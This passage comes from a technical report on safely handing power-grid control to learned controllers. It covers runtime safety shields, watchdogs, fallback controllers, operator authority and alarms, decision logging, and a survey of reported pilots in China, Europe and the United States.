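Protection relays are the last safeguard, and they respond to electrical conditions on the grid whatever the cause. The learned controller's account should not have permission to change their settings, disable them or reset them after a trip. Engineers should make those changes through a separate system. Relays protect equipment but don't necessarily keep customers supplied. If a relay trips one of the two lines carrying 120 megawatts each, the remaining line has to carry all 240.

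A controller can also weaken protection without changing a relay's settings. Suppose a relay trips when the current exceeds 600 amps, and a short circuit at the end of its feeder normally draws 900. The controller then connects sections of a neighbouring feeder to the end of this one. A short circuit at the new, more distant end might draw only 500 amps, so the relay wouldn't trip. The list of allowed actions should therefore include only those that produce arrangements for which protection engineers have checked the relay settings.

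### Watchdogs and lost messages

A watchdog timer detects when the controller has stopped working, which the checks so far can't do because they only examine commands. The controller has to send the watchdog a signal at regular intervals, and if none arrives in time, the watchdog starts the fallback. When FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped unnoticed in 2003, a watchdog on a separate computer could have alerted the staff within seconds.

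The signal the controller sends to the watchdog should show that it is still making decisions. The controller's main calculation can freeze while another part of the program keeps sending "alive" messages, so each signal should include the time of the latest measurements and a new decision number. The watchdog still can't detect a bad decision.

Field equipment needs a preset fallback in case the communications link fails. A voltage regulator, for example, could return to its local settings after two minutes without a valid message. Each command should also carry an expiry time, so that a switch doesn't act on an instruction to close that arrives ten minutes late, when a repair crew may be working on the line. Commands should give the final setting, such as "set the tap to position 7", so that receiving the same command twice has no further effect. If the network delivers "raise the tap by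 one step" twice, the transformer moves two steps.

A link can also fail halfway through a plan, so every intermediate step has to be safe enough to stop at. In the earlier feeder fault, the software opened the switches on both sides of section B before it closed the tie switch to resupply C and D. If communication fails after those switches open, C and D stay without power, but nothing energises the fault. Closing the tie switch first would have sent power from the neighbouring feeder into the fault.

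### Fallback and smooth transfer

The fallback controller takes over when any of these checks requires it. It could be the existing FLISR software for feeder restoration, or the local regulators for voltage. Doing nothing is a poor fallback when the danger comes from the grid itself, as the line trip showed. Some fallbacks are very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the one in an aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which rolls the wings level and pulls up.

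Engineers usually try to prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe, which is difficult for methods such as model predictive control. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof. This could let a utility choose from more conventional controllers, but the checks would then depend on the accuracy of the model they use.

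The change of controller can itself disturb the grid. Suppose the learned controller is holding a generator's voltage at 1.03 per unit and the fallback would choose 1.00. An immediate change would shift reactive power suddenly across nearby lines. A smooth transfer starts from the present setting and fades out the difference:

$$u(t)=u_F(t)+\left[u_L(t_0)-u_F(t_0)\right]e^{-(t-t_0)/T}.$$

Here $u_F$ is the fallback's setting, $u_L$ the learned controller's, $t_0$ the moment of transfer and $T$ the length of the fade. If $T$ is one minute, the setting is about 1.011 after one minute and 1.0015 after three. The fallback must also follow the live measurements while it is idle. Many regulators use the sum of past errors to set the size of their correction, and one that has summed errors for hours without being in control could make a violent correction when it takes over.

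If the learned controller's setting is endangering the grid, the fallback should change it as fast as the equipment safely allows, rather than fade it out slowly. Switches can't change gradually, so a fallback for topology control or restoration has to work from whatever switch arrangement is in place when it takes over.

Returning control to the learned controller needs its own rule. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently. Damare and colleagues return control only if the safety margin, at its present rate of change, would last for a set number of steps. This prevents the two controllers from alternating every few milliseconds. On a utility's grid, someone should also find the cause of the switch before the learned controller resumes, because that cause may still be present even when the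 margin is good.

### Keeping test commands away from equipment

Engineers want the test twin to use the same software, device names and message formats as the control room. As a result, if somebody copies a configuration file, an order meant for a simulated breaker could open the real one. The shield might not stop it, because the order could cut off a customer or endanger a crew without overloading any line.

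The strongest protection is to give the test twin no route to the equipment. Live measurements can reach the twin through a data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction. The twin should also have its own network and passwords, and its device addresses should not exist on the live system, so that no live device would receive a misdirected command. A software "test mode" setting is much weaker, because one wrong click or update can change it.

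The separation also has to keep simulated readings from reaching the live controller. If readings from a simulated fault get through, the controller may respond to an emergency that doesn't exist, with commands that are correct for the false data.

When the controller moves to closed loop, the utility should install the approved version on separate computers in the live network rather than connect the test system to it. The controller's commands should pass through a single gateway that accepts only actions on the approved list, sent from that installation. The test system stays cut off, so engineers can keep simulating blackouts there while the live controller runs. They should regularly check the separation by sending a command from the test system to a spare switch that supplies nobody and confirming that the switch doesn't move.

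## What do operators do during the handover?

The shield, relays and watchdog work automatically, but operators still have to decide when the learned controller may act, check what it proposes and run the grid when it stops. How well they can do this depends on how much time they have and what their screens show.

### Who is in charge

Only one party should be able to command a given switch or regulator at any moment, and everyone in the control room should know which one. The table shows who decides in each mode and what happens if the operator is too busy to respond.

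| Mode | Who decides | If the operator doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Operator or existing automation | The controller's decision stays in the log |
| Advisory | Operator | The recommendation expires |
| Closed loop with a veto | Controller, after a short delay | The command goes out |
| Closed loop | Controller, within its limits | The command has already gone out |
| Fallback | Conventional controller | It keeps running until someone hands control back |

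*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to divide authority between the operator and the software in the AI4REALNET project. Under full human control, the software can gather information and suggest actions, but the operator carries them out. Under joint control, either can act. Under full AI control, the operator combines simple functions into a plan, and the software performs them, normally without intervention. If something fails, the operator must be able to intervene in as much detail as necessary, which on a grid could mean operating individual switches.

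Joint control is probably the hardest to run safely, because two parties may act on the same equipment. The framework calls for two-way communication so that each party knows what the other is doing. A utility could also assign each device to one party at a time, much as HOPS lets its dispatchers exclude a zone from automatic voltage control.

Operators should be able to take back control with a single action that doesn't depend on the learned controller. The "take control" button should act on the gateway, which blocks all further commands from the learned controller, including any already queued. Depending on the task, the fallback controller can hold the grid steady while the operator decides what to do.

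The operator also needs to know how far the controller got. Suppose that in the earlier feeder fault, the controller has isolated section B and restored A, and the operator takes over just before the tie switch closes to resupply C and D. If the controller sent the close command a second before the takeover, the switch may still close. The screen should mark that command as sent but not confirmed, and the operator should wait until it is confirmed or expires before doing anything that assumes the switch is open.

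### When approval is a real safeguard

An operator's approval is a real check only if the operator has time to notice a problem, understand it, compare the possible actions and carry one out.

For an overloaded line, the time available depends on how quickly the conductor heats up. Heating is roughly proportional to the square of the current. If a line's loading jumps from $\rho_0$ to $\rho$, the conductor reaches its temperature limit after about

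$$t=\tau\,\ln\frac{\rho^2-\rho_0^2}{\rho^2-1},$$

where $\tau$ is how long the conductor takes to cover about 63% of a temperature change. Suppose $\tau$ is ten minutes and the line starts at a loading of 0.8. The operator has about ten minutes if the loading jumps to 1.1, six minutes at 1.2 and only two and a half at 1.5. Wind and air temperature change these figures, and protection may trip the line sooner.

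FLISR switching could take five minutes or more when operators had to validate it. Five minutes would leave one minute to spare at a loading of 1.2 and would be too slow at 1.5. So a controller that waits for an overload before recommending an action may leave the operator time only to accept it. Working from a forecast gives the operator time to assess the recommendation and disagree. GridOptions, a tool used by the Dutch transmission operator TenneT, suggests ways to relieve congestion up to 24 hours ahead. It uses optimisation rather than a learned policy, but a learned advisory controller could work on the same schedule.

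Emergency load shedding, by contrast, happens too quickly for an operator to assess a proposal. In the earlier example of a 50-hertz grid that suddenly loses 5% of its generation, frequency falls at about 0.3 hertz per second. If shedding has to start at 49 hertz, that leaves only about three seconds to act, so asking for approval would just delay the response.

People have to approve these fast actions in advance. They can decide how much load the controller may disconnect, which customers it must leave connected, and when to switch it on. They can review its decisions afterwards. A utility that says such a system has "a human in the loop" should explain which actions the human can stop.

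A veto is an intermediate option in which the controller acts after a delay, such as 60 seconds, unless the operator objects. If the operator is too busy to review an action, a useful one still goes ahead without further delay, but a harmful one may too. A veto therefore suits small, reversible changes, such as moving a transformer tap one step, but is a poor choice for disconnecting customers.

### What the screen should show

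The operator needs to see the proposed action, its predicted effect, the alternatives, how reliable the prediction is, and whether current conditions fall outside those the controller was trained on.

Alternatives are important because operators can't search for them all themselves. In *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022) studied a part of TenneT's 110-kilovolt grid where they expected solar farms to cause overloads. It had only seven controllable substations, but there were about 200 ways to reconfigure one of them, 15,000 to reconfigure two and 600,000 to reconfigure three. At one second per power-flow calculation, checking all the three-substation options would take nearly seven days.

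In one simulation of a future day, no single reconfiguration removed all the overloads. A controller that chose the best action at each moment, without looking ahead, also failed. A learned controller found several solutions, some reconfiguring two substations and others three. Choosing among them is a reasonable job for an operator, who may know that a crew is working at one of the substations.

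An invented display for a similar problem could look like this:

| Option | Predicted loading | Likely range | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.10 | 1.04–1.16 | Overload |
| Reconfigure two substations | 0.93 | 0.87–0.99 | Little margin |
| Reconfigure three substations | 0.86 | 0.80–0.92 | More switching, and more to undo |
| Redispatch 40 megawatts | 0.90 | 0.84–0.96 | Payments to generators |

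The ranges could come from conformal prediction, which AI4REALNET researchers have worked on, according to CORDIS. In the simplest version, engineers test the model on 99 past cases that it did not train on, rank its errors by size and use the 95th smallest as the margin. If that error is 0.06, a prediction of 0.93 has a range of 0.87 to 0.99. A new result will fall inside its range at least 95% of the time, provided that conditions resemble those of the 99 past cases. Conditions in an unusual storm may differ, so the operator needs a separate warning of unfamiliar conditions, for example from the $d^2$ measure described earlier.

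The screen should not present the policy's probability for an action as its confidence in that action. A policy can give a 99% probability to an action that is wrong every time, because the probability shows only how strongly training favoured the action.

GridOptions shows operators several plans, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say this reduces over-reliance and under-reliance, but they do not report a test of that claim. They want operators to be able to enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's. They also suggest an alert when the tool recommends an action that nobody has seen before. The tool still needs to show how uncertain its predictions are.

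AI4REALNET has built a more general screen called InteractiveAI. *AINETUS*, Bessa's presentation of the project's open-source software, lists its main parts as a live view of the grid with zoom, a timeline of past events, notifications about risks, and suggestions that the operator can adopt. InteractiveAI connects to learned controllers in Grid2Op, and the project planned to assemble the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. The design follows hypervision, in which one screen combines information from many systems and organises it by task. For example, the operator sees "relieve this line" instead of a dozen separate alarms about the same overload.

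Explanations also need testing with the operators who will use them, because an explanation that seems clear to its developer may not help an operator on a night shift. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7%, supported their claims with tests on people, according to Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*.

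### Too many alarms

The project's alarm functions are supposed to predict when a learned controller will fail, so the operator can step in beforehand. If $p$ is the chance that a decision is bad, $d$ the share of bad decisions that trigger an alarm and $f$ the share of good decisions that also trigger one, the chance that an alarm is justified is

$$\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose the controller makes a decision every five minutes, two in 1,000 decisions are bad, and the alarm catches 90% of the bad ones but also goes off for 5% of the good ones. The operator then gets about 15 alarms a day, and only 3.5% of them are justified. The operator might understandably stop checking them carefully. Cutting false alarms to 0.5% of good decisions would reduce the total to about two a day, with roughly one in four justified.

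In RTE's 2021 competition, controllers had to report how confident they were, and the simulation tested whether they sent useful alarms. Most used hand-written rules to report their confidence. Viebahn and colleagues report that even the best controllers failed more than 30% of the test scenarios, and that alarms based on confidence were about as successful as the controllers. According to CORDIS, AI4REALNET has since used graph neural networks to improve failure prediction, but the CORDIS summary doesn't give the rates of missed failures and false alarms. A utility would need both rates, measured on its own grid, to work out how many alarms its operators would get.

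An alarm also has to come early enough for the operator to act. If it goes off when a line is already at 1.5 times its limit, the operator has two and a half minutes to take over from a controller that has just failed. A useful test would count an alarm as a success only if an operator could still have prevented the overload.

### Over-reliance and workload

If operators get used to good recommendations, they may stop checking them. The chance that a harmful recommendation gets through is

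$$p\,(1-c),$$

where $p$ is now the chance that a recommendation is harmful and $c$ the share of harmful ones that the operator catches. Suppose 1% are harmful and the operator catches 60%, so 0.4% get through. A better version of the controller cuts the harmful share to 0.2%, and the operator relaxes and catches only 10%. The result is still better, at 0.18%. But if a change to the network pushes the harmful share back up to 1%, then 0.9% get through, more than twice as many as at the start.

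Leyli-abadi and colleagues name over-reliance and loss of skill as risks of this kind of tool but don't measure either. AI4REALNET has written protocols for measuring trust, workload and user experience with InteractiveAI, but the CORDIS summary of the project's work up to September 2025 includes no results from operators. The U.S. Department of Energy's comparison of automatic and operator-validated FLISR shows the drawbacks of requiring approval but not the benefits, because it doesn't count the bad plans that operators stopped.

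A simulator experiment could measure the benefit. Experienced operators would work through a normal shift in which a few recommendations are deliberately wrong, without knowing which or how many. Researchers should record how many wrong recommendations the operators accept and how many good ones they reject, then repeat the test after the operators have used the tool for some months, because over-reliance takes time to develop. The test needs many planted errors. If operators catch all of 20, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is still about 14%, even assuming the errors are independent and resemble real ones.

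People who build advisory tools reasonably reply that operators are already overloaded, and that a tool that does some of the searching gives them more time to think. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, made this case at RTE, where operators were dealing with more information, applications and coordination. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, describe similar pressures: more frequent congestion, narrower safety margins and information spread over several systems.

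TenneT's 600,000 combinations support part of this argument, because no operator could check them by hand. But a tool that does this computing doesn't necessarily reduce the operator's workload. Suppose it makes 20 recommendations per shift, each takes three minutes to check, and five of them save ten minutes of searching each. The operator then spends 60 minutes checking to save 50 minutes of searching. GridOptions is also a separate application with its own screen, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues want to integrate it with the rest of the control room. The tool is most likely to reduce workload when operators are planning several hours ahead. This needs to be measured by having operators work the same simulated shifts with and without the tool.

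### Practising without the controller

Operators lose skill partly because they handle fewer faults. If 20 operators share 100 feeder faults a year, each handles about five. If a controller takes over 95 of those faults, each operator handles one every four years, and the faults left to them are probably the hardest.

Simulator practice has to replace that experience. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, say that growing complexity requires faster training by simulation, while experienced operators have little time to teach newcomers. They propose an AI assistant that would help trainees use several simulation tools without learning each tool's interface. It could help trainees explore more cases, but training should also include sessions without it, since operators will need to manage without the assistant if it fails.

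Operators' practice should include taking over from the controller halfway through a job. An instructor could stop the controller after it has isolated a fault but before it has restored power to any customers, and remove some of the measurements at the same time. The instructor should record how long the operator takes to identify the state of each switch and to make the next correct move, and whether any command was unsafe. Some drills should be unannounced, because an operator who knows when the controller will fail will already be watching it.

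The same drills can help set limits on the controller's authority. It is better to base these limits on the time within which operators finish, say, 95% of drills than on their average time. If a line will overheat in six minutes and operators need six minutes on average to take over, the utility shouldn't rely on them to prevent it, because they would be too late about half the time.

Operators can also stay in practice during live work. For a random share of non-urgent problems, they could choose an action before seeing the controller's recommendation, which would also give engineers an independent decision to compare with the controller's. The utility should exclude emergencies because the delay could do harm.

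### Reconstructing a decision

Suppose an operator accepts a recommendation to resupply customers from the South feeder, and the feeder overloads. The controller may have used an old load reading, the twin may have underestimated the effect, or the operator may have missed a warning on the screen. Each cause needs a different fix, and investigators need a good log to tell which one occurred.

The log should record the measurements the controller received and how old they were, the controller's version, the options it considered, its predictions and the shield's response. It should also record who had authority, what appeared on the operator's screen and when, what the operator chose, and when the equipment confirmed the command. All the clocks have to be synchronized, or investigators may be unable to tell whether a warning appeared before or after the operator acted.

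*The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) explains that AI systems are hard to reproduce because their behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as the model, and because the model may not give the same output twice. A utility should therefore store the actual output and any random numbers used to produce it, rather than rely on rerunning the model later.

The reason for a decision is harder to recover, because a neural network doesn't store one. Engineers can change one recorded input at a time and see whether the decision changes. If correcting South's load reading makes the controller choose the other neighbouring feeder, the old reading probably caused the original choice.

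Many utilities may not keep the records needed to reconstruct an AI system's decisions. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. One expert's statement can't establish how common the problem is, but a utility can easily check whether it has the problem by asking an engineer who was not involved to reconstruct a decision from last month. In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for details of each AI system in use, the level of human oversight and the protocols that govern it, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

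### Neighbours with their own controllers

Neighbouring operators can take actions that are safe on their own but harmful in combination. Suppose the three equal lines from the shield example carry 180 megawatts between two areas, and the operator on each side can open one line. Opening one is safe. If they open different lines in the same minute, the remaining line carries all 180 megawatts, which exceeds its limit of 100.

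Each side's shield would have approved its own side's action because it assumed that the other side would do nothing. To avoid such conflicts, the two control rooms can agree on which one switches each shared line, and tell each other about planned actions before carrying them out. The second room to act then has to repeat its safety check with the first room's action included. Each room should also tell the other when its controller goes into closed loop, stops or changes version, because its grid may respond differently afterwards. Joint drills should include a takeover on one side while the other side's controller keeps running.

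RAND, an American research organisation, has studied the related question of what happens as more participants on the same grid adopt AI. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adapts an earlier game-theory model. Its "operators" are generators and load aggregators, not control rooms. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators choose how much demand to serve. Each tries to maximise its own payoff, with a large penalty when total supply and demand don't match.

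At each step, the model cuts off some participants at random and lets one participant change its action, unless it has been cut off. That participant chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{T u(a')}},$$

where $u(a)$ is its payoff and a higher $T$ makes the best action more likely. Participants with AI can choose any action. Those without it can choose only actions close to their present one.

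The researchers ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps, with one, three, six, ten or 12 AI users of each kind. They also tried six AI users among only the generators or only the aggregators. With few AI users, the total payoff rose steadily to around −15,000, close to the best possible value of about zero. As the number grew, more runs dropped to a poor but stable result of about −4.5 million. The paper is unclear about how many AI users it takes for these drops to begin, because the text gives six of each kind for a stable result, while the list of settings gives three for the same result.

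The decline occurred because AI users could choose from a wide range of actions and occasionally chose badly. An AI user could suddenly change its output or demand by a large amount, and participants limited to small steps could not compensate. Acting more often, losing communications less often and choosing the best option more reliably did not cause the decline when the researchers tested these other advantages separately. When they limited AI users to nearby actions as well, the outcome was stable but settled at about −970,000, much worse than with a few unrestricted AI users.

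The link to AI is weak. In the original model every participant could choose any action, so the "AI users" behave exactly like the original participants, and the RAND researchers added the restricted human. Their version of the original model, with no AI in it, already tended to drift to the poor result. The earlier paper had found a similar stable result but not the better one near zero, and the RAND researchers could not say for certain why theirs differed. The random choice rule also makes a wide range of actions risky. If each poor action is 150 times less likely than the best one, the chance of choosing a poor action is under 3% when four are available but 40% when 100 are. But a well-trained controller need not choose at random.

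The model also has no line overloads or cascading failures, and RAND released it as a working paper without formal peer review. A popular summary by RAND overstates the model's realism when it refers to simulations of "a working power grid". No operator in the model tries to understand the others, although the summary says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves.

The result still gives some support to limits on the size of each action, like the tap-step limit at HOPS. It also raises the question of how controllers affect one another, which tests of a single controller can't answer. Neighbouring utilities could investigate this by connecting their actual controllers to a shared twin that includes line limits and outages, and running the same faults with one controller on, then several, then all of them.

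## Has any utility let a learned controller run a live grid?

A utility in China may have let a learned controller run a live grid on at least one day. In June 2026, the country's state news agency reported that a controller trained by reinforcement learning had stopped hydropower units and reconfigured five lines in a county in Zhejiang province. The short report does not make clear whether a dispatcher approved the commands. A search of public sources found no second account, and no well-documented case anywhere of a learned controller running a public grid in closed loop. The search was incomplete, particularly for batteries and microgrids, so it may have missed such a case.

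A controller counts as running a live grid here only if it has a learned policy and its commands reach equipment without a person approving each one. Software described as "deployed" may not qualify, because it may only receive measurements in a control room. The table sorts the main projects by the highest level of control that public accounts support.

| Highest authority | Project | Reinforcement learning? | Who reported it |
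|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop, unconfirmed | Xinchang, China, 2026: reverse flow on a county grid | Yes | State news agency |
| Advisory | Hangzhou, China, 2026: heavily loaded equipment | Not stated | Utility staff, in a newspaper |
| Advisory | Pinghu, China, 2025: help for distribution dispatchers | Not stated | Utility staff, in a newspaper |
| Shadow, possibly advisory | Jiangsu, China, 2020: voltage and losses | Yes | The developers |
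| Simulation only | Zhejiang, China, 2021: line flows | Yes | The developers |
| Simulation only | AINETUS, Europe, 2026: congestion | Yes | The developers |
| Simulation planned | Siemens Energy and Orlando's utility, US, 2026: topology control | Not stated | Trade magazine |
| Laboratory tests planned | PNNL and Amazon Web Services, US, 2026: emergencies | Not stated | Science news site |

### The Jiangsu prototype

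The best-known claim that a learned controller was deployed concerns Jiangsu province, whose grid belongs to State Grid, China's largest grid company. In 2020, *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* described a software prototype "deployed in the control center" there. The prototype exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes and produced a control action in under 20 milliseconds. It was meant to keep voltages in range and reduce transmission losses without overloading any line.

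All of that would be true whether the controller ran in shadow mode, advisory mode or closed loop. But the evidence of its performance consists of numerical studies on snapshots of the grid. If operators had carried out the commands, the developers could have reported the voltages and losses measured afterwards, which would have been a much stronger result. The prototype therefore probably ran in shadow mode, perhaps with its suggestions visible to operators.

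The prototype grew out of Grid Mind, a research programme at GEIRI North America, a California institute that worked for State Grid. The earlier design, which Diao and colleagues published in 2019, also kept a person in charge, with a human operator verifying each action before it was carried out. Shi and Wang's *Grid Mind* (2019) presented a roadmap in which the software would assist operators in the medium term and become the core of grid operation only in the long term.

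*Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Voltage Control for Power Grid Operations*, a Grid Mind paper from January 2020, uses the phrase "closed-loop control agent" in its abstract, which can confuse readers about whether the software controlled a live grid. The same abstract describes the software as a way to support grid operators. The loop is probably the training cycle, which can run entirely in a simulator.

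In December 2020, members of the same team published a fuller account of their tests, *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020). They used 10,433 snapshots that the Jiangsu control centre had recorded between January and March of that year, each with at least one voltage or line flow outside its limits. A full description of the grid took 1,442 values. The controller could set the voltage of each power plant between 0.9 and 1.1 per unit, and the team's own power-flow program calculated the result. The team trained the controller on 9,433 snapshots and tested it on the other 1,000.

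| Controller | Test cases left unsolved | Average steps to solve a case |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 13 | 11.98 |
| Reinforcement learning, with some randomness | 16 | 2.91 |
| Reinforcement learning, no randomness | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation of successful actions | 21 | 1 |

Trying random settings left 13 cases unsolved, the fewest of any method, because it allowed up to 1,000 tries per case. No operator would allow that on a live grid. The learned controller found solutions in one step instead of about 12, but it failed on 22 cases, and random trial solved at least nine of those.

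The snapshots average about 115 a day. If violations were as common in service, a controller with a 2.2% failure rate would fail to solve two or three cases a day. Operators might accept that if the controller handed those cases to them, but the paper doesn't report whether the failed actions made the voltages worse. The real failure rate could also be higher, because the researchers split the snapshots at random, so many test cases probably came from within minutes of a training case.

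The researchers also came close to abandoning reinforcement learning. Training failed without a bonus for solving a case, but took about 900 steps with a large bonus, almost regardless of the size of the penalties along the way. They concluded that the controller was learning mostly from the last, successful step of each attempt, so they collected about 20,000 successful actions by random trial and trained a network to imitate them. This was simpler and worked about as well. If the Jiangsu control centre installed a later version of the software, that version may not have used reinforcement learning.

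In the same paper, the team hoped the work would help promote AI "towards real-world implementation", which suggests that the controller was not yet sending commands to power plants.

No public account of what happened to the prototype turned up. A related project moved to planning instead of live operation. *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), which GEIRI wrote with State Grid's Zhejiang company and that company's Jinhua branch, describes software that relieves overloads in two stages. The software first adjusts generators over a wide area. If a line is still overloaded, a second set of agents transfers load at individual substations. The software is meant to save engineers from running large numbers of simulations by hand, and its developers tested it on actual planning cases.

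Four years after the Jiangsu paper, Di Shi, who had worked on Grid Mind from the start, was the first author of the ISO New England study. In it, Shi and colleagues called practical deployment "nascent" and noted how little research existed on learned controllers in real operation. If a learned controller had been running the Jiangsu grid since 2020, Shi would have had good reason to mention it. A long-running closed-loop deployment is therefore unlikely, though not ruled out, because a utility may keep such work private.

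### The commands in Xinchang

The Zhejiang account is stronger in one respect, because it describes commands and their effect on the grid. According to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), State Grid was testing a dispatch system in Xinchang County. On 12 June, temperatures rose, solar output surged, and power began to flow backwards from the local network towards the transmission grid. The learned agent "instantly responded" by ordering hydropower units to stop and changing the operating arrangement of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines, after which the reverse flow ended.

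If that account is accurate, commands from a learned controller reached equipment on a public grid. The controller was still in advisory mode if a dispatcher had to confirm them. "Automatically" and "instantly" suggest that no one did, but news reports often use such words for software that prepares a switching plan and waits for someone to approve it. The report includes nothing about a safety shield, limits on the controller's authority or a fallback. It also doesn't give the pilot's start date, the number of times the agent had acted, or any case in which it acted wrongly. One success that the company chose to publicise is very weak evidence of reliability.

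The two results Xinhua reports don't measure the controller's decisions well either. The first, a solar forecast accuracy of 97.2%, describes the forecasting software. The second is a rise of about 32% from a year earlier in the area's "local renewable energy consumption rate". Weather, new equipment and growing demand can all change that figure.

The controller can also raise the rate without using any more renewable energy. Suppose the rate means the share of local renewable output that the area consumes. Demand is 100 megawatts, solar plants produce 90 and hydropower 30, so the area uses 100 of the 120 megawatts, or 83%, and 20 flow out. If the controller cuts hydropower by 20 megawatts, the rate rises to 100%, but the area still uses only 100 megawatts and its neighbours receive 20 less. The cut is worthwhile if the outflow was endangering equipment or if a reservoir can save the water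 for the evening, but if the water runs past the turbines, its energy is lost.

State Grid's Zhejiang company could settle the main question by publishing the agent's log for 12 June, showing when the agent issued each command, when each device confirmed it, and who, if anyone, approved it. A list of every action since the pilot began would be even more useful. Xinhua reports that the company plans to expand the system within the province, so other dispatchers will need that information too.

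### Assistants for dispatchers

In accounts from elsewhere in Zhejiang, a dispatcher clearly stands between the software and the grid. The local State Grid company in Hangzhou developed its own "AI dispatcher", called Guangqing. 张, 张 and 张 (2026), in *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*, describe its use during an August heatwave, when demand reached a record 24,851 megawatts. When a 220-kilovolt substation was at risk of heavy loading, the head of the control shift typed in the problem, and the software produced a load map and a plan to supply some customers by another route. Dispatchers then issued the orders themselves. The shift head said this was at least half an hour faster than working out a plan by hand.

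Guangqing covers 505 substations and 9,517 lines, and appears to be far larger than the Xinchang pilot. The company says Guangqing more than tripled dispatching efficiency and raised the grid's supply capability by 18.2%. Neither figure comes with a definition or a comparison group, and new lines or transformers could explain part of the increase in supply capability. The developers say Guangqing differs from general-purpose language models because it incorporates knowledge of the local grid's connections, but the account doesn't identify its learning method, so there is no reason to count it as reinforcement learning.

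An assistant called Qihang has the more modest job of helping distribution dispatchers in Pinghu find information. The dispatchers often have to combine fault data with reports from protection equipment under time pressure. One told China Daily (2025) that Qihang had cut the time spent retrieving information by 30% and made the handling of critical operations over 40% more efficient. These are again the utility's own figures. Faster access to information could be valuable during a storm, but Qihang doesn't control any part of the grid.

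*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control in Power Systems* (Barg, 2021) describes a learned voltage controller developed in Brazil as part of a decision-support tool for the control centres of ISA CTEEP, a transmission company. The tool was meant to advise operators, and I found no evidence that they used the controller in live operation.

### European projects

AI4REALNET is the most substantial European effort to bring learned controllers to grid operators. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, and its partners include the transmission operators RTE and TenneT. Its power-grid software, AINETUS, is now open source through LF Energy, which hosts shared software for the power industry.

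AINETUS includes reinforcement learning agents that recommend topology changes and redispatch to relieve congestion, and an operator decides what to do. Voltage control and dynamic security assessment are planned additions. LF Energy lists the project at its "sandbox" stage and directs transmission operators to validate the agents in Grid2Op before using them in operation. The public evidence for the agents' intended advisory role so far comes from simulation.

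Bessa planned to run the components on a virtual machine at RTE. That would put the software on a grid operator's computers, but not necessarily connect it to the live EMS. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a later step, the transfer of the assistant from simulation to real operation, as one of the project's two power-grid use cases. The researchers want the assistant to cope with real-world conditions and to alert the operator when poor data rule out full autonomy. I found no results from such a transfer, with live measurements and operators on shift, though they would fill a large gap in the evidence.

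TenneT is involved in more than AINETUS, and enliteAI, a small AI company, is also a partner. Neither the LF Energy listing nor Bessa's presentation describes a trial of a learned controller in TenneT's control room. TenneT's use of GridOptions isn't evidence of such a trial either, because that tool has no learned policy.

Engineers from RTE, 50Hertz and National Grid ESO worked on *RL2Grid* (Marchesini et al.), but all its tests of learned controllers were in simulation. Searches for this report found no live trial at 50Hertz, but they did not separately cover each operator's own publications.

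*GridAssist* is harder to classify. Scheibe and Riebesel (2026) presented it at a power-engineering conference in Montreal, but their university's catalogue entry names no utility, learning method or trial. Only the word "automated" in the title phrase "automated, AI-based congestion and fault management" suggests a live controller.

### American projects

Two announcements in July 2026 attracted attention in the United States, but reinforcement learning does not appear in the accounts of either. The first was a partnership between PNNL and Amazon Web Services, which will test AI tools on different scenarios in PNNL's Electricity Infrastructure Operating Center, according to the science news site AZoM. The center belongs to the laboratory, not a utility.

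The method is "neuro-symbolic" AI, which here combines pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of grid physics. One reason for choosing it is that language models can be confidently wrong. The tools could help operators decide how to limit power shutoffs during wildfires or keep supply running in a hurricane. This work is separate from PNNL's HADREC project, which did use reinforcement learning for emergency load shedding.

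The PNNL team also points to data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. Todd Hay, a PNNL engineer, argues that people can't work at that speed and need automated tools and decision support. But decision support won't solve this problem, because the operator reading the advice is still too slow. The planned tests also do not appear to let the AI act without approval.

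In the second announcement, on 22 July, the Department of Energy named 278 projects under its Genesis Mission, a national programme to apply AI to science and technology. The trade magazine POWER lists an award to EPRI for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine", intended for distribution systems. "Agentic" usually means that software can plan and carry out a series of steps, which could range from drafting a study to operating a switch. It is unclear from the award description which kinds of steps this software would carry out, or whether it would learn by reinforcement.

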